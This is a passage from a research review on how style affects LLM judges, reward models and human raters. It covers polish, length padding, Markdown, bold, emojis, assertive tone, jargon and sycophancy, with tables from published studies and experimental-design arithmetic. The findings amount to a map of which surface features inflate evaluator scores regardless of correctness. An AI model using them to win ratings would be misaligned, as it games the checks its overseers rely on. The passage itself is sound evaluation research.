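Polish barely changes the first evaluator's discrimination but lowers its threshold by about half a standard deviation. In *z* units, polish adds nearly the same amount to right answers (0.44) and wrong ones (0.52), so the 10-point interaction mostly reflects the percentage scale.

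The two problems need different remedies. If a developer makes the first evaluator stricter with polished answers until it accepts 80% of the right ones, it will accept 33% of the wrong ones, almost as few as for plain answers. Adjusting the second evaluator to accept 80% of right answers would make it accept 62% of wrong ones. No threshold can fix that, so the developer would have to remove the polish before judging or find a better evaluator.

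Acceptance rates can't show whether the evaluator applies a lower standard to polished answers or whether every polished answer seems more correct to it, because either would produce the same table. The rates also give only a rough estimate of discrimination unless the experiment is large. With 100 independent answers in each of the four groups, the drop in the threshold would be clear, but the 95% interval for the change in *d*′ would run from about −0.65 to 0.48.

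A change may affect more than the threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifts only the threshold. Across 168,000 trials with three models, temperature changed both the threshold and the ability to tell true from false. Experimenters who have numerical scores can also check the assumption that the two curves are equally wide, which they can't do with a single acceptance rate per group.

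The same analysis links acceptance decisions to RM-Bench. If the first evaluator compared pairs of answers using the same impressions, with independent errors, it would score about 90% on easy pairs, 83% on normal ones and 72% on hard ones. The gap between easy and hard pairs would reflect its leniency towards polish. The second evaluator's problem would appear even when style is matched, since it would choose the right answer in only 64% of pairs where both are polished.

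## Running the experiment on human evaluators

An LLM judge can score the plain and polished versions of an answer in separate conversations, so it has no memory of the first when it scores the second. A person who sees both versions of the coat answer will notice that they give the same price and may guess what the experiment is about. People also get tired, learn from earlier answers, and have different preferences. The experimenter therefore has to decide who sees which version, as well as how to write them.

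### Showing each person one version or both

In a within-person design, each participant sees both styles. The most direct form puts two versions side by side. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants compared two wordings of the same scientific claim, one written by a person and one by a language model, and marked which sounded more confident. Each participant judged 20 pairs in random order, with random placement on the left or right, and nobody told them how the texts differed. A side-by-side comparison always reveals that there are two wordings, but that did no harm here because the question was about wording.

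Whether evaluators see one answer or two would matter in a test of whether polish makes a wrong answer look right. If two answers have the same content, evaluators can choose between them only on style, so a side-by-side comparison measures which style people like, not whether style misleads them. Which to measure depends on how the results will be used. Voters on Arena see two answers, while most people who use a chatbot see one.

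In a between-person design, each participant sees only one style. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used this design because people adjust their trust according to the AI's earlier performance. Someone who has just caught a chatbot making a mistake will probably check its next answer more carefully, whatever its style.

The price is a larger sample. To detect an effect of *d* standard deviations with the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, the total number of people is:

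$$N_{\text{both}} = \frac{2(1-\rho)\times 2.8^2}{d^2} \qquad\qquad N_{\text{one}} = \frac{4\times 2.8^2}{d^2}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's two ratings. A third design rotates the versions, so each person sees polished answers to some questions and plain answers to others, but never two versions of the same answer. The first formula still applies, with a lower ρ because the two ratings concern different questions. The table assumes an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, with ρ = 0.5 for two versions of one answer and ρ = 0.3 for different answers.

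| Design | People | Ratings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions of one answer | 196 | 392 | People guess the purpose |
| One polished and one plain answer, to different questions | 275 | 550 | The first answer affects the second rating |
| One version of one answer | 784 | 784 | Cost |

Rotation is usually the best compromise. An experiment can also mix designs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) varied the type of explanation between people but gave everyone four correct and four incorrect answers.

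### More people or more ratings

Asking each person to rate more answers is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of *N* people rates *m* polished and *m* plain answers. If σ is the noise in a single rating and τ is the spread in how strongly different people respond to polish, the variance of the estimated average effect is roughly:

$$\frac{\tau^2 + 2\sigma^2/m}{N}$$

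With 50 people each rating five answers in each style, σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the standard error is 0.11. Doubling the answers per person reduces it to 0.095, while doubling the people reduces it to 0.08. Rating more answers also tires people. Randomising the order of the answers stops fatigue from favouring one style, but tired raters still add noise.

People also differ in how generously they rate, and some questions are harder than others. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) accounted for both with a mixed model, a regression that gives each person and each question its own baseline. They also recorded whether the first answer each person saw was correct, in case that affected later responses.

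Screening out careless raters can also exclude people who sincerely disagree. *From 'May' to 'Is'* admitted only participants who agreed with the majority on at least four of five practice examples. This excludes people who click at random, but also people who interpret the wording differently, so the remaining raters probably agree with each other more than the public would.

### Vignettes, conjoint designs and text as a treatment

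Survey researchers have long used randomised vignettes, which are short texts whose details vary at random between respondents. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) used 48 short texts for each of two countries, varying the style and whether a person or ChatGPT wrote them. About 800 people in each country read three texts each and rated their credibility from 1 to 7, so each text received about 50 ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 (an assumed figure), the standard error for the difference between two texts is 0.30, which is too large to be much use. The standard error for the difference between all the human texts and all the AI texts is about 0.06.

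A conjoint design varies many features at once, setting each at random and independently. For example, if an answer can be written with or without headings, a compliment, jargon, a citation and a confident tone, there are 32 possible versions, and each person sees only a few. Every rating helps estimate the main effect, or average effect, of all five features. But if headings raise the ratings of simple answers and lower those of answers full of jargon, their main effect depends on how many of the versions have jargon, so the mix should resemble the answers people see in practice.

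Randomising which text a person reads does not randomise the features inside it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) sets out this problem, drawing on work by the political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer. The experimenter assigns whole texts but wants the effect of something within them, which this literature calls a latent treatment. A reader's response to a text can be written as:

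$$Y = \beta z + u + \varepsilon$$

Here *z* is 1 if the text has the feature, *u* is the effect of everything else in the text, and ε covers differences between readers. Random assignment makes ε unrelated to the text, but it can't guarantee that *u* is uncorrelated with *z*, which the estimate of β also needs to be correct. For example, the two are correlated if the confident answers also contain more facts. A clean rewrite prevents this by keeping *u* the same.

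### Wu and Aji's flawed answers

Wu and Aji compared human and model evaluators on answers with deliberate flaws. They chose 40 general-knowledge questions and had GPT-4 answer each in 12 ways. The answers were correct, had one of three levels of factual error, or imitated an English learner who made spelling or grammatical mistakes. Each of these six types came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaws.

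Showing every pair in both orders produced 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged these comparisons, an average of 14 each, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. GPT-4 and Claude-1 also judged the answers. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

The results are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. Every competitor here starts at 1000, and only the differences between ratings matter, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, counting ties as half a win. Each cell gives the long version's rating, then the short version's.

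| Type of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
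| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The table only partly supports the study's best-known finding, that evaluators rate answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short correct answers (970), a gap that implies an expected score of about 58%, but only negligibly above long ungrammatical answers (1015). The experts, by contrast, rated answers with major errors (892) well below both ungrammatical answers (1108) and short correct ones (1029). GPT-4 and Claude-1 rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical answers but below short correct ones. Both models rated answers with several minor errors above short correct answers.

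The major errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute playing and yoga. If the crowd rated such answers above average, many workers either didn't read closely or didn't much mind the errors.

Small gaps between the expert ratings mean little, because each type and length of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons. Elo ratings in this study also move by at most 32 points per comparison, so the expert ratings may not have spread out fully. There was far more data from the crowd, whose ratings fall in a narrow range because its members often declared ties and chose inconsistently. Agreement between the crowd and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect), was only 0.08, compared with 0.51 between the two models.

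The preference for long answers may not be a bias, because GPT-4 wrote the short versions as separate answers that contain less, and the judging criteria included the level of detail. The flawed answers were also new texts, not copies of the correct one with errors added. For example, the correct answer about stress recommended support from friends and family, which the published version with minor errors didn't mention.

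Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helped GPT-4 a lot. It rated short correct answers at 1158 for accuracy and long answers with several minor errors at 993, reversing its earlier order. The change made little difference to the crowd, who rated short correct answers at 963 for accuracy and short answers with several major errors at 955. So mixing accuracy with other qualities in a single verdict doesn't fully explain the crowd's poor judgments.

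### Assertive and tentative answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone makes people overlook errors. Five models answered prompts normally and under each of four hidden instructions to use tentative, assertive, simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 outputs, a second rated overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the outputs themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of outputs marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

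| Instruction | Crowd | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd found fewer errors in the assertive outputs, while the researchers found more. Complexity made little difference to how often the crowd found errors. The researchers' figures are rough, since they come from 300 outputs, about 60 for each of the five conditions, and the researchers knew the hypothesis. Even so, the opposite results for assertive outputs are hard to explain without some effect of tone.

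Each model wrote a new answer under each instruction rather than rewriting a single answer, and the content changed with the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe with 500 g of sloes in its normal answer and half a cup in its assertive one. Its tentative answer described ordinary gin. Tentative answers also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer facts that could be wrong.

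The tentative instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so excluding refusals removed about a quarter of the tentative answers but few of the normal ones. The remaining tentative answers may therefore come from easier prompts, though Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions. Comparing the crowd's judgments with the researchers' corrects for a change in the number of errors, but not for a change in how easy the errors are to spot. Word-level edits to a fixed answer would avoid both problems.

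Hosking and colleagues also collected overall quality scores from people who had just checked for errors and from people who hadn't. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with nearly every type of error. An experimenter who wants people's ordinary verdict should therefore ask for it before mentioning errors, or have different people check for errors.

### Recent experiments that hold correctness fixed

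Randomised human studies that keep an AI answer's substance fixed are still rare, and much of the evidence is correlational. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, length was the strongest correlate of how factual people thought an answer was (0.16), but the longer answers may have been better. The human checks in studies of model judges tend to be small.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest recent test of tone. Each of 800 people saw one picture and scenario with a model's moral verdict and its explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers edited individual words to make the tone hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "obvious"). Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones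 and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust in the system hardly differed by tone (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70, respectively, on a seven-point scale).

With about 267 people per tone, the 95% interval for the gap between hedged and confident is roughly 1 to 18 points. The drop may also partly reflect fewer false alarms. Park and colleagues describe the tone figures as averages over the three types of error, but the figures almost certainly include sound explanations too, because the overall rate was near 46%, and people flagged about 58% of flawed explanations and 15.5% of sound ones. A confident tone may therefore make people less willing to report any error, real or not. People also always answered the question about errors first, which may have affected their trust ratings.

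Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of a chatbot's warmth on 199 people, who answered six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both chatbots gave three correct and three incorrect answers, which participants could check online. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones that added emojis, emotional words, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer of more help. People agreed with incorrect answers more often when the answers were warm. The experiment can't show which additions mattered. Participants could also continue the conversation, so later replies may have differed in substance.

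A study with about 100 people per group can reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more in people's average responses. Yazan and colleagues also excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. If warmth makes people more likely to do both, the exclusion hides part of its effect.

Making an answer warmer can also change its other features, and adjusting for those afterwards may not isolate the effect of warmth. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), warmth had no detectable effect on answer length (*p* = 0.80), so length is unlikely to explain any effect of warmth in that experiment. The paper also adds length and readability to its regression, but acknowledges that this can't separate their effects from those of the manipulations that changed them.

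Hedging can have a much larger effect when it is a reliable warning. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging only an AI partner's wrong messages reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34%, though this involved just 36 messages. When the AI's own uncertainty determined which messages to hedge, 29 wrong messages and 13 correct ones were hedged. Acceptance fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong messages and from 87% to 49% for the correct ones, but neither drop was statistically significant.

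An earlier experiment, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), crossed three levels of expressed confidence with three lengths of explanation. More confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the model's answers. Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), adding an explanation to a correct answer without sources raised agreement from 67.2% to 78.2%, and explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers. However, explanations also give readers reasons to assess, so adding one changes more than style.

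Human experiments also need a paraphrase-only control. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) had people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either the originals or versions that models had repeatedly passed on to one another. People rated the processed texts as more credible, with differences of 0.5 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale across the study's measures, whether the original was hedged or assertive. Some of the content may have changed in the process.

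## The measured effects of length, headers, bullet lists and bold text

*Judging the Judges* (Sadman Kabir Soumik) measured how strongly five LLM judges prefer Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two answers to each of 50 questions, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, with the same content. Every judge compared each pair in both orders. In a smaller study, two people chose between the versions in 30 pairs. The last column shows the share of Markdown choices minus the share of plain choices.

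| Evaluator | Bias score, 50 pairs in both orders | Chose Markdown, 30 pairs | Chose plain, 30 pairs | Bias score, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 97% | 3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 83% | 17% | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 73% | 3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 53% | 40% | 0.13 |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% | 0.14 |

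Soumik concludes that four of the judges are biased because they favour Markdown much more than people do. The judges' preferences are clear, but the human benchmark is weak. One of the two human raters was Soumik, who knew the hypothesis, and the two agreed on only 53% of the answers, close to the 50% expected by chance. Soumik excluded a third person's responses because that person picked the first answer every time. The 95% interval for the human rate is about 44% to 70%. Both Gemini models and Claude are well above that range, but the interval doesn't account for how much other people's tastes would differ.

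The order of the answers may also have affected some of these figures. Llama's score is 0.70 on the 30 pairs but 0.40 on the full set in both orders, so the 30-pair figures may come from one order only, with the Markdown version first. Ballı cites an earlier version of the study with scores from 0.76 to 0.92. With the reversed pairs included, the range is 0.10 to 0.76, so some of the original preference was probably for whichever answer came first. The corrected scores are also imprecise. If there were no ties, the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro would run from 0.58 to 0.94, so the ranking of the top three judges is unreliable.

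Changing the prompt had mixed effects. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The more elaborate prompt combined this reasoning with a scoring rubric and showed each pair in both orders. It had corrected many of Claude's verdicts in the test described earlier, but here it raised Claude's preference for Markdown slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less sensitive to formatting.

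### Padding, enriching and truncating

An experimenter can change the length of an answer in at least three ways. They could start with the short answer to the coat question, "£75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter."

| Treatment | New version | Words | Information | A judge of content should prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | "The final price is £75. It goes up to £100 and then, having gone up to £100, it loses a quarter." | More | Same | Neither, or the original |
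| Enrichment | "£75. It goes up to £100, then loses a quarter. The cut is bigger than the rise because it applies to the higher price." | More | More | The new version, if the addition is useful |
| Truncation | "£75." | Fewer | Less | The original, if the explanation is useful |

Only padding an answer by repeating its content can show whether a judge prefers more words or more information. The test is imperfect because repetition is itself a fault, so a judge that favors longer answers may still mark down a padded one for being tedious.

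*Judging the Judges* includes 50 padding pairs and 25 truncation pairs. The padded answers average 178 words, compared with 64 for the originals. The truncated answers keep about 40% of a 485-word answer, cut at the end of a sentence. A positive padding score means the judge prefers the longer text.

| Judge | Padding score, basic prompt | Padding score, elaborate prompt in both orders | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one, basic prompt |
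|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 100% |

With the basic prompt, three judges favoured the padded answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter answer. One of the paper's summary claims is that all five judges penalised the longer text, but its detailed section, table and abstract contradict this. The claim is probably left over from an earlier calculation that confused the longer answer with the answer in a particular slot.

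Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is uncertain. A score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is compatible with no preference unless most verdicts were ties, and the score became positive with the elaborate prompt. That prompt's rubric includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which may encourage judges to reward longer answers.

The basic prompt also doesn't control for answer order. The longer text came first in 34 of the 50 padding pairs, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 0.36. The complete answer came first in every truncation pair. The elaborate prompt avoids this problem by showing both orders. With that prompt, all five judges still scored above zero on padding and chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

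Soumik's padding may have added substance as well as length. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to add detail and elaboration but no new facts, which are hard to separate, and 16 of the 50 attempts were shorter than the original. The instruction in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) is closer to true padding because it calls for relevant but "semantically redundant" sentences.

### When longer answers lose

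Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used school maths problems to test whether length can outweigh correctness, which a padding test on equally correct answers doesn't show. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had the same model make the correct one wordier. The average correct solution grew from 171 to 477 words. They then measured how often reward models scored each correct version, the original and the wordier one, above the incorrect solution.

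| Reward model | Chose the concise correct answer | Chose the wordy correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B (newer) | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the solutions had similar lengths. Its higher accuracy on the wordy versions therefore came from their length or some other effect of the rewriting. AllenAI-Llama-8B, by contrast, often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

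Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer reward models penalize wordiness, and suggest that training data curated to remove a preference for length can leave a model biased against it. A small model wrote the long versions, though, so some of the penalty may be for mistakes or clumsy passages, which a good reward model should mark down.

The extra information in long answers probably explains much of their advantage in ordinary comparisons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that splits an answer's win rate into its general desirability and the amount of information it contains, and attributes the success of longer answers mainly to information. This fits the RATE results, in which naive comparisons overstated the effect of length on reward models.

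Human votes also suggest that extra length matters less when answers are already long. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, the French government's arena. One standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. Long answers may already cover most of what the user wanted, though these observational figures can't show why the difference arises.

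### Bold, lists and emojis one at a time

The Markdown versions in Soumik's study combine headers, bullets and bold type, so a preference for them could come from any of the three. The formatting prompt in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has the same limitation because it combines instructions to use LaTeX (a notation for typesetting mathematics), clear structure and step labels.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, instead varied one element at a time. They collected chatbot answers that contained the element and removed it without changing the rest, which gave 200 pairs per element. The table shows how often seven evaluators preferred the version with the element. A tie counts as half a win, so an indifferent evaluator would score 50%.

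| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Bold had the largest and most consistent effect, although OffsetBias had a stronger bias toward lists and Zephyr was biased against bold. For emojis, the models ranged from a strong bias in favor to a strong bias against. Zephyr's win rate of 26.5% for emojis shows a clear bias against them, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of bias on emojis.

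OffsetBias, NCSOFT's attempt to correct the biases of FsfairX, had a weaker preference for bold than the original but a stronger one for lists.

The pairs came from answers that already had the element, so the win rates measure the effect on the treated. Removing an element may also change an answer's length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for length when it selects answer pairs for its other bias tests.

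In two published examples, bold or list formatting reversed GPT-4's choice between different answers, though two chosen examples can't show how often this happens. In one, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers are correct, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation until Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other in bold. They present this as formatting beating better content, but the notation that gave the first answer its advantage is arguably also a matter of style.

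### Why evaluators differ

Small changes in training data can greatly change a reward model's formatting preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on about 71,600 preference pairs that contained no bold text or lists, then repeated the training with a few extra pairs in which the formatted answer was always preferred.

| Training data | Preferred the bold version | Preferred the list version |
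|---|---|---|
| No bold or lists | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| With 0.7% extra pairs favouring bold | 88.0% | – |
| With 0.7% extra pairs favouring lists | – | 77.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is only about 500 pairs, so two reward models trained on nearly the same data could score formatting very differently.

A preference for bold text doesn't seem necessary for accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for overall quality and one for score differences that track the amount of bold text. This reduced the win rate for bold text from 89.0% to 54.5%. On RewardBench, excluding pairs where formatting might decide the result, accuracy stayed almost the same in three categories and rose from 85.1% to 88.6% in reasoning.

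### Headers, tables and the amount of formatting

Controlled evidence on headers alone is scarcer, but the French votes provide a rough estimate. Zilinskas and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model with formatting terms to 137,113 votes. The table shows how much the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation difference in each formatting element.

| Element | Estimated alone | With the other formatting elements | With formatting, length and language |
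|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

A 19% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 54%. The estimates shrink across the table because the elements tend to occur together. Answers with headers often have bold text and lists too, so the estimate for headers includes some of their effect when headers are the only element in the regression. The last column also adjusts for length and for measures of language such as readability and vocabulary variety, using the 127,092 votes with complete data.

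After all these adjustments, headers keep a modest association and lists keep almost none. Bold ranks above the other elements in every column, as it usually does in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. That agreement is useful because one source has human voters and the other has edited texts. The French estimates are still associations, however, since better answers may also be better organised. Zilinskas and colleagues found no convincing evidence that particular elements work better in combination.

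Neither study measures tables, and Soumik notes that his also leaves code blocks and the amount of Markdown untested. The French regression counts formatting elements but assumes that each extra one changes the log-odds of winning by the same amount, so it can't show whether a tenth bold phrase helps as much as the first or whether heavy formatting starts to put readers off. An experiment could test this by comparing copies of the same answer with zero, one, three and ten phrases in bold.

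### A bullet in front of short and long texts

Ballı's bullet-point test, in which DeepSeek's choices varied with the length of the text, also included two other judges. Each had to choose the version more faithful to a source text. The table shows how often they chose the bulleted version.

| Judge | 1–2 words, English | 1–2 words, Turkish | 16 or more words, Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24% | 43% | 81% |
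| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 89% | 65% |

DeepSeek's preference reverses between short and long texts, while GLM's weakens. An average over all lengths would mostly depend on the mix of short and long answers in the experiment.

Length may not be the cause of these changes. The short Turkish texts came from DeepSeek's truncated run and the long ones mostly from Gemini, so the texts differed in author and completeness as well as length. DeepSeek's two figures for very short texts also differ by 19 points, so something besides length must also matter. Cutting or extending the same set of answers would be a better test.

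The order of the answers could also explain the result. Ballı seems to have put the plain version first every time, and the judges had to pick one. Two versions with the same content are equally faithful, so a judge that broke ties by picking the first answer would never choose the bulleted version. Gemini almost never did, which Ballı interprets as a preference for plain text. Showing the pairs in reverse order would distinguish between the two explanations. The test also only put a bullet in front of a single paragraph, so it may tell us little about lists that break up several points.

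### Differences between types of question

Soumik's Markdown scores vary widely by subject. Each score in the table comes from only ten questions, in both orders.

| Type of question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Coding | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.15 |
| Factual questions | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
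| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Creative writing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.45 |

The breakdown suggests that GPT-4o may like Markdown in factual answers and dislike it in creative ones. These preferences would largely cancel out, which would explain why its overall score of 0.10 shows almost no preference. Claude's overall score also combines different results, since it always chose Markdown for maths and factual questions but had no net preference for creative writing.

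Soumik suggests that structure may make technical answers easier to read. The results of the human comparison aren't broken down by subject, so they can't show whether people also prefer Markdown in technical answers.

The French votes show a partly similar pattern. One standard deviation more bold text went with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice, 28.1% for code and 15.1% for writing. For translations, the odds were 11.8% lower, but the interval included zero. Code blocks had a small effect overall, but they helped in coding tasks (+13.1%) and hurt in writing tasks (−6.1%). These comparisons are exploratory, because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with unvalidated keyword rules, and about a third fell into no category.

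The association between bold text and winning may also depend on the stage of the conversation. When the regression included only formatting, the association was 30.1% for votes after one question and 7.4% for votes after several. People may pay less attention to formatting as they read more of a model's answers, or users who choose to continue may have different needs from those who stop.

### Whether newer judges respond less to style

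The results don't show that newer judges generally respond less to style. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, bold text raised the win rate to 89.5%, equivalent to a signed score of 0.79, while the newer GPT-4o scored 0.10 for full Markdown formatting. But the two studies used different texts and prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than both models, scored 0.76.

Comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.72 with Gemini 3.5 Flash's near-total rejection of bullets is even less reliable, because the second result may reflect the order of the answers. Soumik also ran the judges between April and June 2025, so those scores shouldn't be used to describe judges in late 2026.

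Some newer reward models now penalise wordy answers, but others still favour them. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text, and found that wordier versions of equivalent answers swayed them more than changes in the order of the answers. Showing successive versions of one judge the same pairs of answers, with the same prompt and in both orders, would directly measure any improvement.

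## The measured effects of jargon, tone and citations

Changing an answer's jargon, tone or citations requires changing its words, so it is more likely to alter the substance than changing the formatting is.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested jargon, sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing with them) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones), along with length and list structure. They used 100 questions for each feature, with the same set of ordinary questions from Chatbot Arena for length, structure and jargon. The sycophancy questions contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

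GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer twice, as in RATE, first to strengthen the feature and then to weaken it. The evaluators were four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because those questions needed expertise.

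### Skew and miscalibration

For pair *i*, let *m* be 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 otherwise, and let *h* be the same for the human majority. Bharadwaj and colleagues define two measures:

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \qquad\qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - h_i|$$

Skew is how often the model picks the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from people's. The table shows averages for the reward models. The last column is the share of pairs on which all three people agreed, calculated from the published agreement rates.

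| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration | Unanimous human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 13–15% | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% | 16% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% | 57% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% | 22% |

The reward models chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, so their miscalibration of above 50% on jargon doesn't show a bias towards it. Choosing at random would also disagree with people on about 50% of pairs. The models' choices simply didn't reflect people's dislike of jargon. With vagueness, the models did lean towards the version that people tended to reject.

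For sycophancy, the two measures differed because the reward models and the human majorities chose the flattering version at similar rates, but often in different pairs.

Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. Three people voting by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. The human raters were unanimous on only 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, so the majority vote on a single pair is a poor guide to what most people would prefer. The overall percentages are more reliable because errors on single pairs partly cancel out. The human figure for length has a 95% interval of about 24% to 44%, well below the reward models' 60.1%.

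The LLM judges favored flattery much more than the reward models did. They chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues don't mention showing the judges each pair in both orders, so position may have affected these figures.

### When the rewrite changes the answer

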